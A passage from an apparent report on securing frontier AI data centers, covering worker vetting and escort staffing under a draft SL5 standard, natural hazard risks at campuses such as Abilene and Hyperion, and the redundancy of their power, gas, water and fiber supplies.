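| Microsoft, Pecos, Texas | More than 6,000 at peak | Hundreds |

OpenAI uses the Abilene campus, which has as much computing power as about a million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. The construction figure for Abilene comes from *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* by Souders (2026), an Oracle executive, and the permanent-job figure comes from the trade publication Construction Owners. Hyperion's numbers are from Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, though the radio station KPEL reports that Meta expects to reach 1,000 permanent jobs only by 2036. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026)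 gives the figures for El Paso and Pecos.

The numbers of permanent jobs are rough. At Abilene the guaranteed minimum was just 57, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). In August 2026 Louisiana regulators let Meta keep its job figures for Hyperion confidential, as Mahoney (2026) reported in *Meta's Data Center Will Be the Biggest in the U.S.*

Hyperion's peak construction crew would equal more than a third of Richland Parish's 20,000 residents, so many of the workers will have to come from outside. Even Abilene, a city of about 130,000, could not supply enough. One builder's crews in West Texas came from 37 states, according to ACP, a construction publisher. Workers also leave quickly when another project pays more, and the site then has to vet their replacements. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) cites CNBC reporting that Abilene electricians are leaving for sites that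 pay at least three times as much.

### What each group could do

Construction workers usually work in the halls before the chips arrive. One of them could hide a listening device in a wall, leave a gap in the radio shielding, or record where the power and fiber lines run.

Maintenance contractors come later, for a few hours or days at a time, to service chillers, generators and electrical equipment. They could attach a device to a working machine or disable the cooling during an important training run.

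Permanent staff are the smallest group but have the most access. They include technicians, network operators, security officers and, at sites with their own power plants, turbine operators. Over months, a technician could learn how the alarms work, swap a component for an altered one, or help an outsider get in.

These stages overlap on a large campus. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025 and the first building was running by late September, but about 6,000 workers were still on site in January 2026. A developer could not have justified relaxed checks across the whole campus on the grounds that the chips had not arrived, because part of it had held them for months.

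A compromise made during construction can stay hidden long after the builders leave, because concrete, drywall and cable trays cover it. In 1985 the United States stopped work on its new Moscow embassy after finding that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure. It eventually replaced the top two floors with four new ones, built by cleared Americans, and the building opened in 2000. A hidden transmitter in a data center would need power and a way to get its signal out, and inspectors might find it. A gap in the shielding needs neither, so inspectors have to test the finished enclosure as well as search for devices.

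### What vetting can find

The employer first confirms the applicant's identity, because a criminal records search under a false name would miss the applicant's convictions. It then checks for convictions, confirms past jobs and looks for debts that might make a bribe tempting. For the most sensitive jobs, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them. The employer repeats some of these checks after hiring, because a trustworthy employee can run into debt or come under pressure years later.

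Even workers' identities can be uncertain on a large construction site. *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow, 2026) reports an electrician's allegation that undocumented people worked at the Abilene site. The developer, Crusoe, says it hires only people authorized to work in the United States, and Souders says construction employers there must verify eligibility. The allegation comes from one anonymous worker, and immigration status is not evidence of spying. If the allegation were true, the security problem would be that nobody had reliably established who these workers were.

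Chow also describes layers of contractors and subcontractors at Abilene that spread responsibility for safety downward. The same arrangement could easily weaken vetting. The small firm that hires a laborer is best placed to check that person's history but has the least reason to pay for a thorough check. The draft SL5 standard tells developers to write security requirements into their main contracts and pass them down to subcontractors.

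### The five sensitivity levels

The same draft by Thiergart and colleagues assigns every position a sensitivity level (SenL), based on how much access the position gives to protected models and critical systems. Each level adds to the requirements of the previous one.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Background disclosure form, nondisclosure agreement and periodic criminal-record checks; new screening every 18 months |
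| SenL-2 | The same kinds of agreement and monitoring, for positions with more access |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references; notice of travel; a second person's approval for critical operations |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems; restrictions after leaving the company; new screening every 13 months |

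SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for the custodians of the model weights. Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and SenL-4 staff, needs a continuous SenL-5 escort, and the company must log everything they do.

The disclosure form is modeled on the SF-86, the long questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. But a private employer can't check the answers against intelligence files. It may discover an unpaid loan or a fake degree, but a foreign intelligence service that has spent years preparing an agent will have made sure the agent's record has no such problems.

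Thiergart and colleagues therefore leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, government information or new laws. Government vetting is no guarantee either, since Aldrich Ames spied for Moscow for nine years while holding a CIA clearance. The draft's requirement that two people approve critical operations is valuable because it still works if vetting wrongly cleared one of them.

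Government help would also bring delays. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, Thiergart (2025) said that US clearance procedures are too slow for AI companies. They may be slower than past statistics suggested. The government's *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)* (2026) began counting all cases, which made its reported times longer.

### What employers may ask

The country where a data center stands also limits what its owner can find out about workers.

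| Subject | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | Employers can generally ask, but many states and cities limit when they ask or how they use the answer | Most applicants don't have to disclose "spent" convictions, which the law disregards after a set period | Employers can ask only about offenses relevant to the job, and applicants may lie in reply to an improper question |
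| Debts | Employers can buy a credit report with written consent, except where state law forbids it | Employers need a justification under data protection law | Employers can usually ask only if the job carries financial responsibility |
| Nationality | Most employers can't reject citizens, refugees or many permanent residents over citizenship unless a law or government contract requires it | Discrimination law covers nationality, with an exception for proportionate national security measures | The law bars ethnic discrimination, and singling out a nationality can count as an indirect form of it |

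A developer could not use its Texas questionnaire unchanged in Frankfurt. If a German technician concealed an old conviction that a court later considered irrelevant, the employer might have no grounds to dismiss them for lying. Even in Texas, the company could not copy the government's whole security clearance procedure. Federal law prohibits most private employers from using lie detectors and bars most medical questions before a job offer, whereas the SF-86, the government's clearance questionnaire, includes questions about mental health.

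Access to government vetting also differs by country. An American company can request a clearance for an employee only if it has a government sponsor and work that requires classified access. The UK government's *IPSA Policy May 2021* (2021) lets accredited contractors sponsor their own employees. Canada screens employees who work on government contracts with security requirements, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Personnel security screening*. A developer with no government work probably couldn't use any of these systems.

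### How many escorts a site needs

If a campus brings in 600 unvetted workers to replace the cooling system in its Red Zones, and one escort can watch five people, it needs 120 escorts on every shift. The five-to-one ratio is an assumption, because the SL5 draft doesn't set one.

The number of escorts to hire is much larger. Round-the-clock work takes 168 hours a week, so each post needs 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. The campus would need 504 escorts, more than the permanent staff expected at Abilene, even before allowing for holidays and illness. If work ran for only 60 hours a week, it would need 180. Groups that work alone in separate rooms might need two escorts each to meet the two-person rule, which would double these figures.

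A remote town could hardly supply the escorts. Graham, Texas, has fewer than 10,000 people and may soon have to house thousands of temporary workers for a proposed project. A housing study found only about 30 vacant houses there, according to Olney Enterprise's *Data Center Boom Could Magnify Graham Housing Shortage* (2026). A developer could put up temporary housing and fly in escorts, but it would still have to find and vet them.

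Hiring so many escorts would also weaken security, because each must hold SenL-5, the level designed for people trusted with the model weights. A company that would otherwise have 50 people at that level would have more than 500, and a foreign service would need to recruit only a few of them. Vetting the 600 workers to SenL-4 wouldn't help, because people at that level need escorts too.

Keeping most of the work out of Red Zones is more practical. A developer can finish and inspect each hall before connecting it to the protected network, fence off halls still under construction, and put chillers and generators where contractors can service them from outside. If only 50 workers need to enter a Red Zone, ten escorts per shift are enough. But the architect has to plan for this before construction, because moving the chillers' pipes and valves out of a running hall would require hundreds of workers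 inside.

### Cleared workers near laboratories and bases

Some places have many residents who already hold security clearances, usually because a national laboratory or military base is nearby. A developer there could recruit retired security officers, technicians and veterans who are used to the rules of restricted areas. They are also good candidates for escort jobs, which require reliability more than expertise in AI. Federal land programs may bring more data centers to such places.

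A security clearance doesn't always carry over to a new job. US agencies decide separately whether someone can hold a government or contractor job, a position of public trust, or a security clearance, according to RAND's guidance on government vetting. A developer without classified work generally can't keep a new employee's clearance active. The clearance then shows only that the employee passed a government investigation in the past, which is useful evidence but doesn't replace continuing review.

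The laboratory or base also needs its cleared workers. The engineering consultancy Thornton Tomasetti says cleared staff become the critical path for classified work, meaning a shortage of them delays the whole project. If a laboratory employed 10,000 cleared people, a data center that hired 504 escorts from it would take about 5% of them. AI developers can usually pay more, so the government could pay for clearances and then lose the people who hold them.

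Abilene, home to Dyess Air Force Base, shows a milder form of this competition. The base is preparing for an expanded mission, and the Texas Tribune reports that its expansion and the arrival of data-center workers are both tightening the supply of housing. A local builder said houses now take two months longer to finish. The base and the data center also both need skilled trades, but none of this shows that the base has lost cleared staff to the data center.

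A nearby laboratory or base helps fill a few dozen guard, escort and technician jobs. It does little for construction, which needs thousands of electricians and pipefitters, most of whom have never held a clearance.

### Suspicion based on nationality

The Chinese government can put legal and family pressure on its citizens abroad, but nationality is very weak evidence of whether a particular person would give in to it. Some people cite this pressure as a reason for AI companies to keep Chinese nationals, or all foreigners, away from sensitive sites. Such a ban would also miss the host country's own citizens who spy for money or out of resentment, as Aldrich Ames did.

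American employers that hire only citizens could be breaking the law. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claim that the company's export-control checks discriminated against immigrants with permission to work. Export rules can require a license before certain foreign nationals see controlled technology, but they don't give a company general permission to hire only citizens.

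A ban would also be impractical for AI companies. Thiergart says that an extremely high proportion of their technical staff are not US citizens and that the companies can't replace those in critical positions. Thiergart argues that the United States should treat anyone who wants to work on its side and can pass suitable new checks as an asset.

A fairer policy is to ask everyone at the same sensitivity level the same questions about foreign government ties, debts and relatives whom a hostile state could threaten, and to limit access only when the answers justify it. This is also likely to work better, because a technician who expects to lose the job for reporting that state security visited their parents in China may never report it.

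## Natural hazards and climate

Engineers rate a natural hazard at a site by how often it occurs, how intense it gets and how much damage that intensity would do. Hazard maps usually cover only the first two. A map may show that a site has a 1% chance of flooding a meter deep in any year, but the damage depends on whether the transformers stand on the ground or on a two-meter platform.

### Return periods and expected loss

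A hazard's return period, T, is the average number of years between events of at least a given size. A "100-year flood" has a 1-in-100 chance of happening every year, including the year after the last one. The chance of at least one such event in n years is

chance = 1 − (1 − 1/T)^n

Over 15 years, a plausible working life for a data center, the chance of at least one 100-year flood is 1 − 0.99^15, or 14%, where 0.99^15 is the chance of getting through all 15 years without one. For a 500-year flood, the chance is 3%.

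The formula holds only if the yearly chance stays the same. If a warmer climate turned the 100-year flood into a 50-year flood, the chance over 15 years would rise from 14% to 26%.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes the standard US flood maps, which rely largely on past records and cover river and coastal flooding better than flooding from rain that overwhelms drains. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data* (2026) uses these maps and 30-year climate averages to screen the country for building land, so it can't show where conditions are getting worse. *How high-resolution data translates flood risk into financial risk* (Singh, MacFarland and colleagues, 2026) projects river flooding under four climate scenarios for squares 30 meters across, which is fine enough to distinguish one building on a campus from another.

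Expected annual loss is the average yearly cost of a hazard over a very long period. Analysts multiply the yearly chance of each possible event by the damage it would cause, then add up the results. Suppose a one-gigawatt site has a 1% chance each year of a flood that does $1 billion of damage and a 0.2% chance of one that does $10 billion. Its expected annual loss is 0.01 × $1 billion + 0.002 × $10 billion = $30 million. Two-thirds of that comes from the larger flood, which probably won't happen during the site's lifetime.

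An average annual loss of $30 million is less than 0.1% of what the site costs to build, but a developer with one site can't rely on the average alone, as an insurer with a thousand such sites can. The developer will lose nothing in most years and might lose $10 billion in a single bad one, so it also needs to know the worst plausible loss.

### What fails first

**Earthquakes** tip over racks, pull pipes from their joints and crack the porcelain insulators on transformers. The building may survive but be unusable, because ordinary US building codes aim to save lives more than to keep a business running. Broken pipes are a growing concern now that AI racks are liquid-cooled. *Insuring AI* (2026), a paper by the reinsurer Swiss Re, cites a 15-year review in which liquids caused nearly 24% of data center loss costs, though most of those losses did not involve earthquakes. Designers can bolt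 down racks, fit flexible pipe joints and set a building on bearings that absorb much of the shaking, but they can do very little about a fault that breaks the ground under the building.

**Floods** usually reach the electrical equipment first, since transformers, switchgear and fuel pumps often stand at ground level. Raising them before construction is fairly cheap. XDI's *2026 Global Analysis of Planned Data Centres for Physical Climate Risk* models planned sites with both weak and strong designs. In Louisiana, where river flooding was the main hazard, 4 of 12 sites were high-risk with the weak design and none with the strong one. But in Nouvelle-Aquitaine, on France's Atlantic coast, all six sites were high-risk with either design.

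Flooding can cut off a data center's power and road access even if the building is raised. In 2025, floods in central Texas damaged substations and transmission lines and kept maintenance crews from reaching data centers, according to First Street's *Climate risk in global data center markets* (2026).

**Hurricanes** generally bring down public power lines first, often far inland, and then damage roofs and outdoor cooling equipment. Strong roofs and well-anchored chillers withstand most winds. Storm surge near the coast is harder to handle, and building on higher ground is the best protection. Swiss Re warns that a single storm crossing Texas could hit many campuses and the infrastructure they share, so a backup site in the same region may not help.

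**Tornadoes** can be very violent, but each one hits a narrow area. Swiss Re estimates that about 40% of US data center capacity, including planned sites, is in places with at least three days a year of tornadoes rated EF1 or stronger (winds of 86 mph or more). That count includes tornadoes anywhere in the surrounding area, so a particular building is far less likely to be hit than the count suggests. More than a quarter of capacity is in places with at least three days of large hail a year.

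Hail and flying debris hit the roof and outdoor cooling equipment first. A data center has a wide, nearly flat roof with many openings for pipes and cables, so damage can let rain in above the servers. Thicker roofs and screens around the chillers help against hail and weaker tornadoes. Protecting every outdoor machine from a direct hit by a violent tornado would be extremely expensive. A tornado can also cross the gaps between buildings on one campus.

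Severe weather caused a third of losses in Zurich's business insuring US data center construction over the past three years, more than any other cause, according to 许, in *极端天气成AI数据中心新威胁*. A Zurich executive partly blamed the move to cheaper land in places such as West Texas and Tennessee. Much of that land used to be sparsely populated, so the records of past storms there are often poor.

**Wildfires** can shut down a data center without burning it. Utilities may switch off power lines in dry, windy weather to avoid starting a fire, and smoke can clog air filters hundreds of miles away. Cleared ground and fireproof walls protect against flames, and a site can close its outside-air vents if it has enough cooling without them. An evacuation is harder to design for because guards may have to leave the model weights behind, which could expose the weights to theft.

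**Heat** reduces the capacity of the cooling system when the site needs it most. In July 2022, temperatures in Britain passed 40°C and cooling failures caused outages at Google and Oracle data centers in London. *Assessing data center operating headroom for extreme weather* (Talib, 2026) explains that engineers choose equipment for a "design day" based on at least 20 years of past climate data. On a hotter day, chillers remove less heat and generators produce less power. Operators can install extra equipment or use chips that tolerate warmer coolant. Nvidia's latest servers can run with 45°C coolant, which is easier to cool with outside air on a hot day.

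**Drought** matters most to sites that cool by evaporating water. If a town cuts a site's water supply, the site may have to change how it cools or shut down temporarily. According to Fortune (2026), 517 of 809 planned US data centers are in areas that had drought warnings in the past year.

Dry cooling, which releases heat to the air without evaporating water, avoids much of this problem and can still save energy. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) compares liquid cooling with air cooling across 19 climate zones. Liquid cooling had a median saving in cooling energy of 45.2% when paired with dry cooling and 42.8% when paired with evaporation, although the better choice depended on the climate and the coolant temperature. But power plants also use water. *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid* (2026) models proposed sites in Michigan and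 finds that they would deplete water in river basins beyond their own. A site with dry cooling may therefore still depend on a distant power plant that is short of water.

**Cold** gets less attention. Talib notes that diesel can thicken until it no longer flows to the generators, and that some chillers won't start below a minimum temperature. Heaters and winter fuel solve both problems if the owner has them in place before the first severe winter.

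A data center can stay offline long after a disaster while it waits for replacement equipment. Allianz Commercial's *The data center construction boom* (2026) reports waits of up to 50 weeks for new transformers and up to 80 weeks for switchgear, the equipment that controls and isolates circuits. A tornado that destroyed only the main transformers could stop a site for almost a year while billions of dollars of undamaged chips sat idle. Large chillers can also take months to replace, though rented units may provide some of the cooling in the meantime. Keeping spare equipment off-site would shorten these delays.

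Fire has been the costliest problem for data centers so far, accounting for well over half of the €700 million in insurance claims that Allianz Commercial analyzed. Natural catastrophes came second. Many of the fires probably started inside the buildings, and the choice of site does little to prevent such fires.

### A national map of data centers and hazards

Esparza, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Meets Natural Hazard Risk*, compared the locations of 2,660 US data centers with two government datasets. The first is FEMA's National Risk Index, which rates each census tract (a small area used for population counts) for many hazards, six of which they used. The second records power outages at 15-minute intervals from 2014 to 2022.

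Hurricane risk and wildfire risk were both clustered geographically. Their Moran's I scores were 0.982 and 0.527, on a statistic that is near 0 when risk is scattered at random and near 1 when tracts with similar risk sit side by side. A local version of the test then compared each tract with its neighbors to find patterns that were unlikely to be due to chance. In these patterns, a high-risk tract among other high-risk tracts is a hot spot, and a low-risk tract among other low-risk tracts is a cold spot.

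| Hazard or outage measure | Data centers in hot spots | Data centers in cold spots |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 913 (34%) | 1,157 (43%) |
| Tornado | 793 (30%) | 713 (27%) |
| Earthquake | 765 (29%) | 439 (17%) |
| Wildfire | 275 (10%) | 1,187 (45%) |
| River flooding | 259 (10%) | 652 (25%) |
| Coastal flooding | 251 (9%) | 1,198 (45%) |
| Number of power outages | 502 (19%) | 448 (17%) |
| Length of power outages | 320 (12%) | 824 (31%) |

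A data center can be in several hot spots, so the rows can't be added together. Esparza and colleagues conclude that data centers are generally in cold spots, but for tornadoes, earthquakes and the number of outages, more are in hot spots.

The paper also identifies places with both a high hazard and frequent outages. It counts 265 data centers in combined hurricane and outage hot spots and 263 in combined tornado and outage hot spots. Each is about 10% of the total. The paper gives these shares as 0.099% and 0.098%, which are a hundred times too small, as are several of its other percentages. The results for earthquakes and outages combined are identical to those for earthquakes alone, probably because of a copying error, so they are best ignored.

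To find safe places to build, Esparza and colleagues scored counties in the combined cold spots from 0 to 1, using a weighted sum of hazards, outages, property values and social conditions. The lowest scores were in Koochiching County, Minnesota (0.091), and Schoolcraft and Houghton counties, Michigan (0.095 and 0.096). Five more of the 15 counties they list are in the same two states. None of the 15 had a data center.

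The study is weak evidence that Koochiching County is the best place for an AI campus. Its outage data cover whole counties, so they don't show whether a plot is beside a reliable substation or at the end of a long rural line. Missing values were also estimated from neighboring areas. Schoolcraft, Koochiching and Cook counties each have 538 outages, which looks more like an estimate than three separate counts.

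FEMA's index estimates losses to the people and property already in a tract, then adjusts them for social vulnerability and the community's ability to recover. An empty field can therefore score much lower than a city with the same earthquake hazard, and a poor town can score higher than a rich one on the same river. This is useful for planning disaster relief, but the index leaves out most of the property that would be at risk once a $44 billion campus was built.

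The study also leaves out building design, heat, drought and cold. The omission of cold matters in Koochiching County, one of the coldest places in the mainland United States.

The choice of map can greatly change estimates of earthquake exposure. The insurer MS Amlin counted 670 US data centers planned or under construction and found only 3% in states with high earthquake risk, according to IT之家's *保险公司报告：美国6700亿美元待建数据中心面临强对流风暴威胁* (2026). Esparza and colleagues found 29% of existing data centers in earthquake hot spots. New projects may be avoiding California, but much of the difference probably comes from rating whole states instead of census tracts.

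### Climate projections and who pays for them

Most of the recent projections come from organizations with a commercial interest in the subject. XDI and First Street sell climate risk data, and Schneider Electric, whose estimate Allianz Commercial cites, sells power and cooling equipment. The World Economic Forum's *The $3.3 trillion climate question* (2025) relies on data from S&P, which also sells climate analysis. One exception is a 2026 academic study led by Christina Karamperidou of the University of Hawaiʻi, described in the University of Kansas' *Rising heat, humidity threatens cheaper AI data center cooling methods*.

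| Projection | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| XDI | Expected yearly damage from 11 hazards at 2,595 planned sites, under very high emissions | 154 sites (6%) are high-risk in 2026 with weak designs |
| First Street | Share of capacity in 97 markets that exceed set hazard thresholds | 79% faces high flood, wind or wildfire risk; 54% faces heat or drought |
| Schneider Electric | Fall in the present value of existing data centers, before any adaptation | $388 billion, or 38% of their value |
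| World Economic Forum | Total climate costs for today's data centers, under high emissions | $3.3 trillion by 2055, more than two-thirds of it from heat |
| Karamperidou and colleagues | Hours too hot or humid to cool with outside air alone | More such hours over the past 45 years, with further increases to mid-century |

First Street's 79% and XDI's 6% can both be right because First Street rates whole markets, while XDI rates individual sites. A market passes one of First Street's thresholds when 7.5% of the surrounding area floods to more than 10 centimeters. XDI calls a site high-risk when expected annual damage reaches 1% of the building's replacement cost. XDI's calculation excludes the servers, which make up most of an AI data center's value.

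Neither includes earthquakes, and First Street ranks the San Francisco Bay Area as the sixth-safest market in the world. It ranks London second-safest, although it uses the 2022 failures there as its example of heat damage. London's weather is mild by world standards, but the equipment that failed was built for cooler conditions.

The two dollar figures are not comparable. Schneider Electric discounts future losses, so a dollar lost in 2050 counts for less than one lost today, while the World Economic Forum adds up costs over three decades. Schneider's numbers imply that the world's data centers are worth about $1 trillion, less than a third of the Forum's total.

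Projections for 2100 matter little to a developer whose site may run until 2041. Many climate scientists also think the very high emissions XDI assumes are unlikely, and XDI describes the scenario as a stress test. XDI's 2026 ratings are more useful because they hardly depend on future emissions.

XDI and Schneider Electric agree that much of the risk to data centers lies off-site. XDI modeled 138 European data centers and found that including the surrounding infrastructure and supply chains raised expected disruption tenfold, to nearly 2% of the year, or about a week. Well-run data centers lose far less time than that today, so the estimate may be too high, but the Texas floods show that off-site damage can disrupt data centers.

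Karamperidou and colleagues studied a cheap cooling method that operators can't rely on for the hottest AI racks, so their results apply only indirectly to frontier sites. Their most useful finding is that in several regions the worst days are getting worse faster than the average day. A chiller chosen using past weather records could therefore work through average summers for years and still fail on an extreme day.

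### Ratings for four campuses

The table gives rough hazard ratings for the areas around four frontier campuses: OpenAI's in Abilene, xAI's in Memphis, Meta's in Richland Parish in northern Louisiana, and the Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses. The ratings follow broad patterns in federal maps and records from the US Geological Survey (USGS), FEMA and the weather agency NOAA. The risk at each plot may differ from its area's rating, especially for floods, because a few meters of elevation can change the risk.

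| Hazard | Abilene | Memphis | Richland Parish | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Low | High | Low to moderate | Low |
| Flood | Low to moderate | High near the Mississippi, lower on the bluffs | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Hurricane | Low | Low | Moderate | Very low |
| Tornado and hail | High | High | High | Moderate |
| Wildfire | Moderate to high | Low | Low to moderate | Low |
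| Heat | High | High | High | Moderate |
| Drought | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

Memphis has the most serious single hazard because it is close to the New Madrid seismic zone, which produced earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more in 1811 and 1812. The USGS has estimated a 7–10% chance of similar earthquakes in any 50 years, and a 25–40% chance of one of at least magnitude 6. If the yearly chance is constant, the equivalent figures over 15 years are about 2–3% and 8–14%. A magnitude 6 earthquake at the far end of the zone might do little harm in Memphis. A repeat of the 1811 earthquakes could damage the campus, the power network and the bridges over the Mississippi at the same time, and repairs to the campus would be delayed because crews would be needed more urgently elsewhere.

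Abilene faces little risk from earthquakes but a high risk from storms and heat. A tornado struck the city in May 2019, and a large wildfire burned just south of it in 2022. Swiss Re names Abilene as a place where developers are building data centers so close together that one storm could hit several.

The Louisiana campus is on flat land in a wet region, about 200 miles from the Gulf coast. Hurricanes weaken before reaching it but can still bring down power lines and drop heavy rain. XDI's Louisiana results suggest that good design can prevent most flood damage to the buildings, though not to the roads and power lines around them.

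New Carlisle has the mildest hazards of the four, apart from its cold, snowy winters. XDI nevertheless includes Indiana, but not Texas or Louisiana, among the 30 states and provinces worldwide with the highest risk of disruption from heat. This may be because XDI defines extreme heat relative to the local climate. A chiller in Indiana could be more likely to fail at 40°C than one in Abilene, where engineers expect such days.

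### What a week offline costs

A site that serves users starts losing revenue as soon as it goes offline. *Aquifer Thermal Energy Storage*, a paper on cooling data centers with groundwater, cites an estimate that each megawatt supports $25–50 million of revenue a year. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would lose about $480–960 million in a week. The loss would be smaller if other sites could serve some of its users, and larger if customers left for good.

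A training run loses much less work in an outage if the developer has saved checkpoints. A $44 billion site loses about $6.9 billion in value each year if its hardware lasts five years and everything else lasts 15, so a week offline wastes roughly $130 million. With hourly checkpoints, repeating the lost work costs at most about $800,000 more. The new model also arrives a week late, which could easily be the largest cost, but developers don't publish how much such a delay would cost them.

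A checkpoint stored at another site is useful only if enough working chips are available to continue the training run. A developer with a second large cluster could resume within days, while one with a single site might have to wait 50 weeks for a replacement transformer.

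## Power, fuel, water and fiber routes

A data center's dependency footprint is everything outside the fence that must work for the site to run. For an AI campus, this mainly means substations, transmission lines, gas pipelines, water supplies and fiber-optic cables, along with the roads that bring fuel and spare parts. Distance doesn't determine what belongs to the footprint, which may include a gas field 200 miles away but not a substation next door that serves only the town.

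### Tracing the Abilene campus outward

Public documents show much of the footprint of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, all eight buildings were probably running by November 2026, with 824 megawatts for the computing equipment. The whole campus, including cooling, should need about 1.2 gigawatts.

*Abilene Data Center Development*, by the builder Mortenson, describes the two substations that supply the site's grid power. The smaller one can deliver 200 megawatts and connects to the Abilene Northwest transmission line. The larger one can deliver 1 gigawatt and reached full power in March 2026. Three of its five main transformers are temporary. Mortenson installed them because permanent ones were slow to arrive, and expected to replace them by October. A spare transformer already in service lets the substation keep running if another fails,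 but it wouldn't help if a tornado crossed the whole 12.5-acre plot.

The campus also has gas turbines with a capacity of 360 megawatts, according to permit documents cited in Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. If the larger substation failed, the turbines and the smaller substation could together supply at most 560 megawatts. That is less than half of what the campus needs, even if its internal wiring could send the power to any building.

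The gas route is less certain. In August the pipeline company Energy Transfer (2026) reported that it had completed "another" 14-mile branch line in Abilene, off its Hugh Brinson Pipeline. The company doesn't name the customer, but the campus is an obvious candidate. Even if two branch lines serve the campus, it still depends on one main pipeline.

Water matters much less at Abilene. The campus uses dry cooling and recirculates the same water, according to Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025). Each building takes a million gallons of city water for the first fill and then about 50,000 gallons a year for maintenance. The city relies heavily on one treatment plant, according to the Texas Water Development Board's *Project Funding Request* (2025). The campus could probably keep its chips cool through a long failure at that plant, though the lack of water would affect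 staff and firefighting sooner.

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana faces far more water risk than Abilene. Meta expects the campus to use 500–600 million gallons a year from an aquifer that also supplies towns and farms, according to WBRZ's *Meta's Louisiana data center causing concern over water usage*. That is over a thousand times the water Abilene needs each year for maintenance.

Fiber routes are the hardest to trace. Lightwave's *FiberLight deepens West Texas fiber reach with new 1,400 route-mile build* reports that FiberLight is adding a third separate route into Abilene, but it doesn't identify which cables serve the campus. The missing information makes the site harder for outsiders to assess and perhaps slightly harder to sabotage.

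### Redundancy and diversity

A site with two supply routes has redundancy, but it has diversity only if the routes do not fail together. Hyperion will have two 30-mile, 500-kilovolt power lines, both running to the same switching station in Sterlington, according to The Center Square, a news service. If one line falls, the other can still carry power, but a serious fire at the switching station could cut off both.

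Adding power plants doesn't necessarily diversify a data center's power supply. Blum (2026), in *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*, reports that Meta will pay for ten plants, up from three in the original plan. Energy Transfer is building a 12-mile branch pipeline to help fuel the local utility's plants. If several of the ten draw on that pipeline, one break could shut them down together, and Hyperion would have to rely on power from elsewhere on the grid.

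Suppose each of two power feeds is down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, the chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If some failures have a shared cause, the chance is

both down = s × u + ((1 − s) × u)²

where u is the share of time each feed is down and s is the share of that downtime with a cause that stops both feeds. The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to overlap.

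| Downtime with a shared cause | Chance that both feeds are down | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 32 seconds |
| 1% | About 1 in 90,000 | 6 minutes |
| 10% | About 1 in 10,000 | 53 minutes |
| 50% | About 1 in 2,000 | 4.4 hours |

If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the site loses both feeds about a hundred times as often as it would if all failures were independent. The yearly average also does not show that these outages are rare but long. If each feed fails once a year for nine hours and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, the site has a nine-hour blackout about once a decade.

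A third feed would do little for this site if the same event could stop it too, because the chance of losing all three would still be about 1 in 10,000. Moving one of the two existing feeds to a different corridor and substation would help more but would be slow. Transmission upgrades take 5–10 years, compared with about two years for a data center, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Grid Reliability in the Era of Large Load Growth* (2026).

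The 10% is only an illustration. Utilities rarely publish the real figure for a given pair of lines, and it can be much higher than a reader would guess from the map. In July 2024, about 60 data centers connected through some 30 substations dropped off the grid because of disturbances on a single line in Virginia.

### Two contracts, one trench

The same test applies to fiber. Suppose a developer buys service from two companies, each with a 100-mile cable to the same city, and the cables share a trench for 10 of those miles. If accidental cuts are equally likely at every mile, and any digger who hits the trench severs both cables, a tenth of the cuts to each cable also sever the other. If cuts put each cable out of service 0.1% of the time, the site loses both about 0.01% of the time. If the second company rents strands inside the first company's cable, almost every cut stops both services.

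A bridge that carries both cables may be only a few hundred feet long, so accidents there are rare and the formula estimates a low risk. The formula doesn't apply to sabotage, because saboteurs could look for the bridge and cut both cables there.

Contracts with two fiber companies are weak evidence that their cables follow separate routes. The developer needs maps of both routes from the building to the far end, a contractual minimum distance between the routes, and notice before either company moves its traffic to another cable.

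### On-site gas

Behind-the-meter power, which comes from generators built at a data center for its own use, can shorten the wait for electricity. In Abilene, for example, the project added a gas plant because the 200-megawatt substation was too small, according to the construction magazine ENR. Crusoe says the turbines will ultimately serve as backup in place of diesel generators.

Some sites will depend on gas from the start. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lists on-site gas as the only power source for two planned campuses, in Shackelford County, Texas, and Doña Ana County, New Mexico. A site's power arrangement determines which failures can stop it.

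| Power supply | Regional blackout | Pipeline failure | Long freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, with diesel backup | Runs until fuel or permitted hours run out | Keeps running unless the grid is short of gas-fired power | Grid may fail; diesel deliveries may stop |
| Grid, with gas backup | Runs at whatever level the turbines can support | Runs on the grid, without backup | May lose both |
| On-site gas only | Keeps running if the pipeline does | Stops | Stops if the gas does |

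Diesel has the advantage that operators can store it in tanks beside the generators, whereas natural gas usually arrives as the turbines burn it. At full power, 360 megawatts of turbines would use roughly 80 million cubic feet a day, and storing one day's supply as liquefied gas would take a refrigerated tank of about a million gallons. Turbines that can also burn diesel are probably simpler, within the limits of the site's air permit.

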